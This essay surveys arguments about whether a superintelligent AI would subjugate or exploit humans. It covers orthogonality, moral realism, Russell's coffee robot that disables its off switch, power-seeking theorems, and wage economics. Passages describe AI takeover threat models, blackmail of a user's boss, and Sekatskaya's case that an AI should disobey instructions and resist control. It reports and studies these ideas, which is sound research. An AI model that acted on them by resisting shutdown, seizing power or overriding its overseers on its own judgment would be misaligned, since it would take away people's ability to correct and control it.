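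Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, avoid this problem by learning from human writing which next step is plausible. Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge in the process, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. If someone asked such a model to design a paperclip factory, it might suggest new materials, but Heylighen puts the chance that it would suggest human flesh at zero.

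An intelligent agent probably needs a filter, but the filter need not be moral. Chess programs cope with the same huge number of possibilities by concentrating on moves that look likely to lead to a win, and nothing except winning affects their choice. A burglar who notices open windows and ignores the architecture is also filtering by relevance. In one of Heylighen's examples, which counts against the figure of zero, an AI tries to save a user's job by looking for evidence it could use to blackmail the boss. Developers could train an AI not to do this, but its good behaviour would then depend on their success as well as on its intelligence.

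Learning from human writing makes an AI less likely to misunderstand its instructions as badly as the machines in some older stories. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a chatbot that was told to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the chatbot knew what people would think of the plan, but much weaker evidence of what a superintelligence would want.

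### Whether there are moral truths for an AI to find

In a 2020 survey cited in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), about 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted moral realism or leaned towards it, but the view remains disputed. If it is false, a superintelligence would have no moral truths to discover, though it might still come to share human values in some other way.

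Bentham's Bulldog (2023), in *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, argues that if moral truths exist, a superintelligence would probably find them. On this view, a superintelligence that wants only paperclips is like a superintelligent creationist, which is possible to imagine but unreasonable to expect. Evolution shaped human minds for survival and reproduction, yet people discovered mathematical truths that had nothing to do with either. A machine that could understand mathematics even better should be able to understand morality too. Bentham's Bulldog still gives the orthogonality thesis a probability of nearly 50%, and puts the chance that AI will end humanity at about 8%.

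In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) also compares morality with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial will all reach the same result if a proof is correct. But Sekatskaya expects only "a decent chance" of similar agreement about morality, because what the moral truths are and how anyone discovers them are still open questions.

Moral mistakes are harder to detect than mistakes in mathematics or engineering. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and bad engineering mistakes make bridges fall down, but a plantation that relied on slaves could still produce a good harvest. One reader of the essay by Bentham's Bulldog compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres. On this view, reasoning draws a thinker towards a nearby centre, where all the beliefs fit together, but nothing shows which centre's beliefs are also true.

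If that is right, an AI's final values would depend heavily on the values it started with. A reader in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who become increasingly intelligent. Neither would have to change sides, because they support their countries for historical rather than logical reasons. *Bounded Morality* (2026) links moral competence to the capacity to think, but it measures moral progress against a fixed moral objective and does not claim that everyone would converge on the same one.

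Häggström described a middle position, based on a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI's goals might change as it thinks but could settle into only a few stable sets. Designers would then have less choice than the orthogonality thesis implies, and they would need to give the AI initial goals close enough to a good stable set.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

Dung argues that even if a superintelligence discovered that slavery was wrong, it might not care. It might write better ethics papers than any human philosopher and give excellent moral advice. But if its only final goal were to make paperclips, it would have no reason to follow that advice itself.

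Moral internalism seems to solve this problem because it holds that sincerely judging an act right brings some motivation to do it. In the 2020 survey, about 41% of metaethicists accepted internalism or leaned towards it, while 45% favoured the opposite view. If views on internalism and moral realism were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. The real figure is probably lower, since Dung notes that moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists think that moral judgements motivate only psychologically normal or rational people, or that other motives can outweigh this motivation.

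Dung's most important point is that even the strongest form of internalism would not make people safe. Strong internalists usually accept that there could be a professor of ethics who can always say what she ought to do but never feels any inclination to do it. They only deny that she is making a real moral judgement when she calls something wrong, perhaps because she is using the word as other people use it. They would have to say the same about an AI that called killing wrong and then killed everyone.

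The argument that a superintelligence would be moral faces a problem whether or not knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it. If it does, intelligence may not be enough to know moral truths. If it does not, an AI could know every moral truth and ignore them all. A defender might say that an AI without real moral knowledge would not count as a superintelligence, because it would fail to understand something important. But the AI would be no less dangerous, because it could still predict what people would call wrong and how they would react, and work out how to stop them.

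The behaviour of clever people is mixed evidence on whether intelligence makes people moral. In a summary of the paper, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so their departure is weak evidence either way. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were early supporters of Hitler. Wernher von Braun, one of the most gifted engineers of his time, designed the V-2 rocket, and thousands of concentration camp prisoners died in the programme that built it.

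Thomas Jefferson is a better test, because he knew slavery was wrong. He called it a "moral depravity", and in 1784 he proposed banning it from new western territories. Yet he enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime and freed very few. His moral judgement seems to have motivated him somewhat, as internalists would expect, but not enough to make him give up his way of life.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that most humans suffer from weakness of will, but a fully rational AI would not. Having a strong will would help if the AI already wanted to do what was right. But if an AI wanted only paperclips, weakness of will would not be what kept it from acting morally, and a stronger will would make it more dangerous.

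Aaronson also objects, in a passage that Bentham's Bulldog quotes, that if intelligence and goals were independent in practice, it would make no sense to hope that education makes people morally better. A possible answer is that moral reasoning weighs some desires against others but cannot create a desire from nothing, as one reader suggests in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*. If someone claims that people ought to paint bananas purple, a listener can keep asking why, and only an answer that appeals to something the listener already cares about will convince them. Education may make people kinder because most of them already dislike suffering, so when they learn that an animal can feel pain, they begin to care about how others treat it. A mind that had never cared about suffering would learn the same fact without beginning to care about how the animal is treated.

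The philosopher Peter Railton, whom Dung discusses, made a more cautious case for linking intelligence and morality. Railton cited research on mental deficits in psychopaths and suggested that the abilities to respond to evidence and to moral considerations may develop together. If they do, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without making it less intelligent.

Dung points out that developers can train existing systems to pursue almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some programs that play video games have learned to move in circles forever because this earns them points. But Dung leaves open whether developers could do the same with a superintelligence, whose abilities would be much broader. If they could not, a superintelligence would have fewer possible goals than Bostrom thought, though those goals might not be any kinder.

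### Whether a moral superintelligence would leave people free

The premise that morality forbids enslaving people, which seems the safest of the four, probably holds for exploitation, because exploiting people means disregarding their interests, and most moral theories condemn that. It is less secure for subjugation, which does not always involve disregarding anyone's interests. A superintelligence might care a great deal about people and conclude that they would be better off under its rule.

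Parents reason in a similar way when they stop a toddler from running into the road. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society should not force adults to do things for their own good, partly because people usually know their own interests best. A superintelligence might know those interests better than they do. Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, also made an exception for peoples he considered backward, arguing that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" provided that it aimed to improve them. If a famous defender of liberty could reason this way about other people, a well-meaning superintelligence might reason this way about all humans.

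Mill's exception was a mistake, and a better moral reasoner might recognise that. Running one's own life may be valuable even for someone who does it badly. If so, a moral superintelligence might give people advice and let them ignore it, unlike Williamson's humanoids. It would still have to decide when to intervene. Police officers who stop a man from beating his children do not subjugate him, and a superintelligence that only prevented nuclear war might leave people freer than they are now. But it might later forbid other things, and people might have no way to remove it.

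A moral superintelligence might also give human interests less weight than those of other minds. Many people believe that animals matter, but humans still kill tens of billions of land animals for food every year. Kant's ethics offers people some protection, because it requires even a far more intelligent being to respect the dignity of every rational being. But Kant thought that animals lacked this dignity and that people could use them as mere means. A superintelligence might set a higher standard for dignity, which humans failed to meet. Chalmers thought that if an AI valued humans only as one kind of conscious or intelligent life among others, their chances of survival would be unclear at best.

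Häggström uses a more extreme case from Bostrom to show that moral truth might not save humanity. If pleasure were the only thing that mattered, a perfectly moral AI would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram each second. Human brains are very inefficient at this, so the AI would use their matter too. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would reserve the Milky Way for humans and animals and leave a hundred billion other galaxies for hedonium. But people could insist on this only if they were able to choose the AI's values, which they couldn't do if every superintelligence automatically followed the moral truth.

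Some people who expect a superintelligence to be moral accept that morality might not favor human survival. Bentham's Bulldog thinks the risk is small but writes that if killing humans were objectively good, the AI ought to do it. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though it might not involve harming anyone. These views are consistent, but someone who fears being enslaved would not feel much safer on hearing that a superintelligence would do it only if it were right.

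A superintelligence might also have moral objections to how people treated it. Sekatskaya argues that an AI that discovered its instructions conflicted with morality would have a duty to disobey them, and would be especially likely to reject any that treated it as a mere tool. In Sekatskaya's view, a superintelligence able to rewrite itself might keep its concern for people only if they respected its autonomy in return. A reader in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* suggested that AI systems might think carefully about their values and conclude that humans were evil for enslaving them.

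People might not be able to tell whether a superintelligence that wanted to rule them was moral. It could claim that morality required it to take control, and support this with arguments too difficult for any human to check. A misaligned AI that wanted power for some other purpose could make the same claim and give the same arguments.

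## The argument that only evolved creatures want to dominate, 2014 to 2026

The best-known dismissal of the fear assumes that intelligence brings no goals with it, whereas people who expect a superintelligence to be moral assume that great intelligence brings good ones. Its proponents say that people want to rule one another because they descend from apes that competed for rank and mates. A machine has no such ancestors and so no such wish, they argue, and anyone who expects it to enslave people is attributing a human motive to it.

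### Alpha males, elephants and orangutans

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker has made this argument several times. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and he thinks the goal must come from elsewhere. He attributed history's murderous despots to natural selection, which shaped testosterone-sensitive circuits in one species of primate. He found it telling that many prophets of technology never imagine an AI that develops "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

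In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), Pinker compared the fear that a superintelligent AI would enslave humanity with a fear that jet planes, which already fly better than eagles, will swoop down and carry off cattle. He argued that human brains combine reasoning with goals such as beating rivals and gathering resources because natural selection is competitive. An AI designed by engineers could just as easily resemble the shmoos in the comic strip *Li'l Abner*, which use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

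The neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, made a similar case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. In their view, people connect the two because intelligence helped their ancestors gain social rank. Among other intelligent animals, female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans live mostly alone. Male elephants fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

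The argument is a good answer to Kevin Warwick, who had inferred that machines would dominate humans directly from their greater intelligence. But many of the researchers who worry about AI already agree with it. Pinker's remark that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" could serve as a summary of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a machine would not inherit the human resentment of masters. These researchers disagree with Pinker about what follows. If intelligence doesn't supply goals, it won't make an AI kind, and the AI might take control of people to achieve a goal unrelated to dominance.

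Orangutans are a good example of the danger. People have pushed them towards extinction, largely by clearing their forests for timber and palm oil. The people who run the plantations want the land, and few of them feel any urge to dominate orangutans.

Pinker addressed this reply in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019), where he distinguished the fear that machines will enslave people out of a desire to dominate from the newer fear that they will subjugate people by accident, while single-mindedly pursuing a goal that people gave them. He rejected both. He argued that the newer scenario requires engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge of everything without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands a simple request. Pinker regards the ability to balance conflicting goals and understand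 what a speaker means as part of intelligence.

That is a fair criticism of stories in which an AI takes an order too literally. But an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted and still pursue something else, as an employee can understand the boss's wishes and ignore them. Pinker added that an AI that wanted power would be helpless without human cooperation. People might still cooperate for money without knowing its plans. He also assumed that progress would be slow. In 2018 he knew of no project to build AGI, but OpenAI said in its charter that year that it would try to build it.

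### The robot that fetches coffee

Zador and LeCun's article set off an argument on Facebook, which *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces. Stuart Russell replied with a toy world in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some chance, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for getting the coffee is to press the button. The robot needs no hatred, love of power or survival instinct to choose this plan, and Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

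Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best plan. He argued that in the real world, people might retaliate or build other robots solely to protect humans. A robot too powerful for anyone to retaliate against could protect itself in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador compared killing humans to solving X + Y = 4 with X = 642 and Y = −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer.

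Suppose the human has a 1% chance of switching the robot off before the coffee arrives. The robot succeeds 99% of the time if it leaves the human alone, and always succeeds if it presses the button. But if pressing the button also creates a 5% chance that other people will destroy the robot first, it succeeds only 95% of the time and does better to leave the human alone. Russell was right about the world he described, and Zador was right that a different world can have a different best plan. In both worlds, the robot spares the human only when attacking would not improve its chance of success.

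Zador's robot with a force field would harm nobody, but people could never again switch it off. Russell replied that this was one of the things he wanted to prevent. Losing the ability to switch off a coffee robot would be a nuisance, but it would come close to subjugation if the system ran the police and the food supply.

LeCun accepted the logic but doubted that anyone would build such a robot. He said its reason to protect itself would disappear once it had delivered the coffee. In his view, designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and incompetent not to include a way to correct the goal later. He compared this to car brakes, which manufacturers fit because cars without them would kill people. If a machine still went wrong, he argued, people could attack it physically or use a second machine designed only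 to neutralise it. He thought the second machine would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

These answers vary in strength. A robot with a short task has little reason to seek lasting power, but companies also want AI for open-ended work, such as running a business. People can correct an AI's goal only if the AI lets them, and an AI with the wrong goal has a reason to stop them. The claim that specialists always win is doubtful, since fire brigades specialise in putting out fires and some buildings still burn down.

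Both sides then cited Facebook as evidence. LeCun pointed out that the company had stopped trying to maximise clicks several years earlier, and he saw this as how people normally correct a bad objective. Russell replied that Facebook had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people, the mistake LeCun had said only stupid people would make. When LeCun claimed that anything that threatened humanity's existence would have to be designed to do so, Russell offered fossil fuel companies as a counterexample. He argued that nobody had created them to endanger humanity, but that in pursuing profit they had outwitted the rest of the human race over climate change.

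Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award in computing with LeCun, thought the two sides might differ over how much risk to accept. LeCun and Zador seemed content with a 99.9% chance that people could give AI the right values, and Russell was not. By then, hardly anyone was arguing about evolution. Even if an AI has no inherited urge to dominate, people still have to give it safe goals and keep the ability to change them.

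Some writers still make the simpler dismissal. A 2026 article in the online magazine Persuasion responds to a call for an international treaty to ban superintelligence, and dismisses the idea that AI systems will "grow their own goals", decide that humanity is a nuisance and exterminate it. The author sees chatbots as the latest step in a long history of programming languages, so that anyone who types a request in English is writing a program. When the author asks a self-driving Tesla to go to the grocery store, it works out that this means the local Safeway. The author also suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" in predictions about AI, and finds the result much more plausible because AI could help people deal with asteroids, pandemics and famines.

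Russell's coffee robot is a problem for this argument because it has not developed a goal of its own. A person told it to fetch coffee, and the danger comes from how it carries out the order. The Tesla example shows only that AI can interpret a request sensibly. An AI powerful enough to save humanity would probably also be powerful enough to rule it.

### How often power is useful

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, thought both sides were debating the wrong question. In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, he wrote that they should have asked how likely it is that seeking power is the best plan for an AI, or that an AI will learn to seek power, given the real world and people's beliefs about what goals an AI may have.

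Turner had worked on the mathematics himself. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) studied agents in simple artificial worlds. Each world is a set of states, such as positions in a game, and the agent acts to move between them. Each state has a reward, a number for how much the agent values being there. The agent is optimal, meaning it always takes the course that earns the most reward.

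Suppose such an agent stands at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, and the right path leads to a junction from which the agent can reach B, C or D. It stays forever in whichever end state it reaches. If the four rewards are drawn at random in the same way, each state has a 1 in 4 chance of being the best. The agent goes left only if A is the best, so it goes right three times in four, even though it has no desire for power or choice.

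The result does not depend on random draws. Any four different rewards, say 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, of which 6 put the 10 on A and 18 put it somewhere on the right. Turner and colleagues used such rearrangements to prove that, in worlds with the right symmetries, the path with more options is best for at least half of the arrangements, whatever the rewards are. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) later raised the figure to at least three-quarters for an agent avoiding a dead end in one toy world.

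They defined the agent's power in a state as, roughly, the best reward it could obtain from there, averaged over the goals it might have. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in A gets 0.5 on average. An agent that can choose the best of B, C and D gets 0.75. By this definition, an agent that turns right is seeking power, even if its only goal is to reach C.

Shutting an agent down is like sending it to A, because it can do nothing afterwards. In the video game *Pac-Man*, a player who runs into a ghost goes to the "game over" screen, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of other situations. The best policy therefore avoids the ghost for most ways of assigning rewards, even though most of these rewards look nothing like the game's real score. Immediate death might be the best choice for only one in a million ways of assigning rewards.

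The results about shutdown apply to agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. An agent that maximized only the reward from its next step would compare only the first state on each path. With random rewards, it would be as likely to go left as right.

These theorems cover agents that always take the best possible action. Trained AI systems rarely do that in complicated environments, so the theorems do not show that such systems will seek power. Turner treated what systems learn in training as a separate problem in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

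A bigger difficulty is that developers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. If they want the agent at the fork to stop at A, they can put the reward of 10 there, and it will go left every time. The 18 arrangements that favour the right matter only if developers have poor control over what the agent ends up valuing. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but think it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

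The proportions also depend on how the modeller divides up the world. Someone could split A into five states, one for shutdown on each weekday, and suppose the agent might value each differently. Five of the eight end states would then be on the left, and the best one would be there five times in eight. Rejecting this split because the weekday of a shutdown seems a silly thing to care about would mean assuming something about the agent's goals.

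### What an agent with unknown goals would do

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek the same things. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are picked at random from all possible desires, and asked what it would probably do.

Gallow distinguished what would be useful to have from what makes sense to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and they would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would delay the delivery.

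If Sia's desires are random and it faces a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either one, even if the choice is between exterminating humanity and taking up gardening. Gallow did find some biases when Sia has more options or makes a series of choices.

One bias is towards actions with predictable results. The expected value of an uncertain action is an average of its possible results, and averages tend to be middling. Among several options, a predictable one is therefore more often the best, and also more often the worst.

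Sia is also biased towards keeping its present desires, at least in simple cases. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Two of the three possible outcomes involve keeping its desires, so if Sia is equally likely to value any of the three most, it keeps them two times in three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes the general principle, arguing that an agent can rationally pursue its goals without trying to preserve them.

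Like Turner's agent at the fork, Sia tends to choose actions that lead to more choices later, but this tendency can lead it to risk its own survival. Gallow imagined a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Many more plans begin with playing than with stopping, so a Sia with random desires would probably pull the trigger. It is also not clear that killing all humans would give Sia more choices, since other people often force an agent to make decisions.

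A bias toward an action may not make that action likely. Gallow pointed out that a person asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Sia's desires are odd, however, because how much it values one possible world is independent of how much it values any other. It might love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Most familiar goals are more orderly. Someone who wants to cure diseases, win votes or make paperclips usually prefers more to less, and money and computers help with all three. Gallow's results are a good reason not to infer catastrophe from rationality alone, but an AI with more orderly goals might seek resources much more often than Sia would.

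Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reached a more mixed conclusion. Tarsney defined power as the range of results an agent can bring about, including results it can only make more or less likely. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one position over another if it can do everything there that it could do in the other, and more. If the position improves the agent's prospects in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it.

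Real choices are rarely so clear, because gaining one kind of power usually means giving up another. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest will take the veto, but an agent that wants one outcome and cares about nothing else will take the boost, because the veto would give it only an 11% chance. Tarsney used a choice like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose.

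An agent is much easier to predict when it is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent can do better than that, whatever it wants, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Most agents with a good chance of getting near-absolute power would be tempted, unless they already expected to do very well without it or the attempt would require too great a sacrifice. In a world where many powerful people and AI systems keep one another in check, a bid for power would be risky and might rule out other things an agent wants, such as a quiet life, so its behaviour would be much harder to predict without knowing its goals.

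This result matters to the fear of a superintelligence because such an AI might come closer to absolute power than any person or animal has. Zador and LeCun's elephants are poor evidence about that situation, because no elephant has had the chance to control everything. But Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals. Developers might manage to build systems that dislike seeking power, or that would use it well.

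### Competitive motives without apes

Pinker, Zador and LeCun also assume that a machine without primate ancestors would lack primate motives. Other processes might produce something similar.

An AI that did not evolve might still learn to seek dominance from human writing. To predict what an ambitious character will do next, a language model needs some grasp of ambition. That doesn't make the model ambitious, but it might act like such a character when carrying out real tasks. Researchers have begun to test this possibility in experiments.

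Training can also turn a means into an end. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Evolution did something similar to people, who crave sugar because sweet foods helped their ancestors survive. If controlling others regularly earned an AI rewards in training, for example in war games or business simulations, it might come to want control for its own sake. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations, and points out that many of the known examples involve very simple agents.

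Competition between companies is also a form of selection, like the selection among machines that Butler described. In the 2019 debate, Richard Mallah warned that people had strong incentives to sell AI before it was safe enough. But this selection does not necessarily favour domineering machines. Most customers want a helpful assistant, and a company that sold a bossy one would lose them. The pressure might be different for systems that earn money by outwitting rivals. Selection for self-preservation would be strongest among programs that spread without anyone choosing them, as computer viruses do.

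### From keeping options open to ruling people

An agent that keeps its options open need not try to rule people. Thorstad distinguishes the claims that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help him in many ways, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Most people want a salary, but few would rob a bank to get rich, and hardly anyone tries to take over the world.

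Thorstad's example shows that an agent can find power useful and still decline to seize it. But Thorstad declines because of scruples, and an AI without them would decline only if seizing power seemed to require too much sacrifice or risk.

As Bales pointed out, gaining power does not always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so meek that they would give way to anyone who suggested different toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People compete for power when they want different things and will not give way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense would disempower others. They conjecture, but have not proved, that far-sighted agents would gather resources at others' expense.

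Suppose a person stands at Turner's fork and can close the path on the right. The agent has a reason to keep that path open. It could pay the person, explain why it wants to pass, build another path, or lock up or kill the person. The theorem doesn't show which of these it would choose. Guarding a prisoner takes effort for as long as the prisoner lives, while paying the person or building another path might take very little effort.

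## Whether people would be worth exploiting: the economic argument, 2008 to 2026

An AI with the power to control people would still need a reason to keep them. Feeding, housing and guarding eight billion people would take resources that it could use for its own goals, so it would have to get something in return. It might want their labour, the matter and energy in their bodies, or only that they stay out of its way.

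### Bodies, sunlight and rivals

The best-known argument that an indifferent AI would kill people comes from Yudkowsky (2008). Such an AI would neither hate people nor love them, he wrote, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". He had in mind an AI with molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. It could rearrange the solar system by itself, so it would not need robot armies, blackmail or economic pressure. In a later version, which the economist Caplan (2016) quoted, an AI that leaves people alive gives up whatever else it could have made from the same resources. Caplan agreed that AIs would not automatically be nice.

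Taken literally, the argument that an AI would use people for their atoms is weak. All human bodies together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass. An adult contains about four grams of iron, so an AI that wanted iron would get far more by mining it.

The argument is stronger when it concerns what people need to stay alive. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die, whether or not the AI had any use for their bodies. It could also take energy from the Earth's forests, crops and animals. If it cared nothing for them, it would have reason to burn them whenever they yielded more energy than it took to collect them. It could do this only once, but that would be enough to kill the people who depend on them.

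People might also be a threat to a superintelligence, because anyone who had built one could build another that might become a serious rival. Killing everyone might be simpler than watching everyone forever. But the AI could prevent a rival by taking away the chip factories and data centres, which are much easier to watch than eight billion people. Once it was far enough ahead, it might have nothing to fear from any rival people could build. Until then, it would have a reason to control people, but not to make them work.

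Some people find it reassuring that humans have not wiped out cows. Farmers keep cows because nobody knows how to turn a cow's materials into something that produces milk and beef more cheaply. Horses are a less comforting example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 but about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Many of the remaining horses are kept because people enjoy having them. Once horses stopped being useful, they needed human affection to survive in large numbers, and an indifferent AI would have no affection for people.

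### Why people would make poor batteries

In *The Matrix*, the machines keep people alive for their heat and electricity. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 10 million joules, an average of about 116 watts, which is slightly more than an old-fashioned light bulb uses. Unless the captives lose weight, they can never give off more energy than their food supplies, so the machines would do better to burn the food.

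Body heat is also hard to turn into electricity. A heat engine needs a difference in temperature, and the smaller the difference, the less of the heat it can convert. If a person's skin is at 34°C and the room is at 20°C, the laws of thermodynamics limit the engine to converting less than 5% of the heat, or about 5 watts per person. A power station that burned the same food might get nearly 40 watts.

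Captives generating electricity on exercise bikes would use more energy than they produced. A fit person might generate 100 watts for eight hours, or 0.8 kilowatt-hours, worth less than 20 cents at ordinary American prices. Muscles waste about three-quarters of the energy they use, so the rider would need roughly 2,700 extra kilocalories of food. The machines would lose by this arrangement whether they paid the riders or forced them to pedal.

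In the film, the machines also have a form of fusion power, which would mean they don't need people. An AI that exploited people for a practical purpose would have to want something they can do, such as repairing machines or solving problems.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

David Ricardo set out the principle of comparative advantage in 1817. It holds that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work for which it gives up the least other output. By this principle, people could be useful even to an AI that did everything better than they could.

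In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses two imaginary countries to explain comparative advantage, then argues that it would not save humanity. Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works for 26 hours and Sylvania for 50.

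Now suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, while Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns. Freedonia then swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Each country ends up with 30 buns and 30 hot dogs, but Freedonia has worked for only 25 hours and Sylvania for 45. Freedonia gains from the trade even though it is faster at making both goods.

The economist Noah Smith applied this principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Computing power is limited, so a computer doing bookkeeping can't spend the same hour designing a new drug. If the drug is valuable enough, it makes sense to leave the bookkeeping to a person, even one who is slower and makes more mistakes.

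Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, modelled what might happen to wages in an economy where computers could do all valuable work. In the model, computers eventually take over all the "bottleneck" work, which growth depends on, but may leave people some of the "supplementary" work, which growth can do without. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's suggestion that computing power might go to problems such as fusion energy and defence against asteroids, while much of today's work is never automated because it isn't important enough.

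People would keep some jobs in this economy, but the cost of computing would limit their pay. If a computer could do an hour of someone's work for $2, an employer who cared only about cost would pay that person at most $2. Restrepo found that the share of national income going to workers would fall towards zero as computing power grew. If everyone went on strike, economic output would hardly fall.

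*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, points out that comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage people can live on. It uses a standard model in which output is Y = AL<sup>a</sup>K<sup>b</sup>, where L is the amount of labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. The wage equals the extra output from one more worker, aAL<sup>a−1</sup>K<sup>b</sup>.

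Suppose that a is 0.6 and that AI systems able to do any job increase the supply of labour a hundredfold. If nothing else changes, wages fall by about 84%. If b is 0.4 and capital also grows a hundredfold, wages stay the same. But some resources, such as land, are hard to increase. If b is only 0.3 because production also depends on a fixed supply of land, wages fall by about 37% even though capital grows as much as labour.

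Better technology could raise wages again, and Epoch AI thinks this might continue for many years. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the number of AI systems could keep rising and push wages down.

In the past, wages could not stay below the cost of food for long, because workers who could not afford to eat died, and the resulting shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI systems don't eat, so the lower limit on wages would become the cost of the energy they run on. Epoch AI estimates that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence level within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Wages might hold up better if laws protected human workers from competition or customers preferred to hire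 humans.

The same calculation applies to slavery. A slaveholder pays no wages but still has to provide food, shelter and guards. If people's work were worth less than their food, an AI that cared only about output would lose by enslaving them, just as an employer would lose by paying them enough to live on.

A superintelligence might not want human help even if it were free. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of chess, where a person working with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone. Doctors who use AI to diagnose patients also often do worse than the AI alone. The supplement says varied advice might be valuable, but argues that a superintelligence could get more variety by designing many different AI minds, which would also use less energy than people. These examples concern work where people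 make an AI's decisions worse, so they don't rule out separate, simpler jobs that an AI could leave entirely to people.

### When taking is better than trading

In a 2024 essay, Yudkowsky replies to people who think the solar system is so large that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that had enclosed the Sun could let that light through and lose very little energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman with a fortune of $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that alone gives him no reason to pay.

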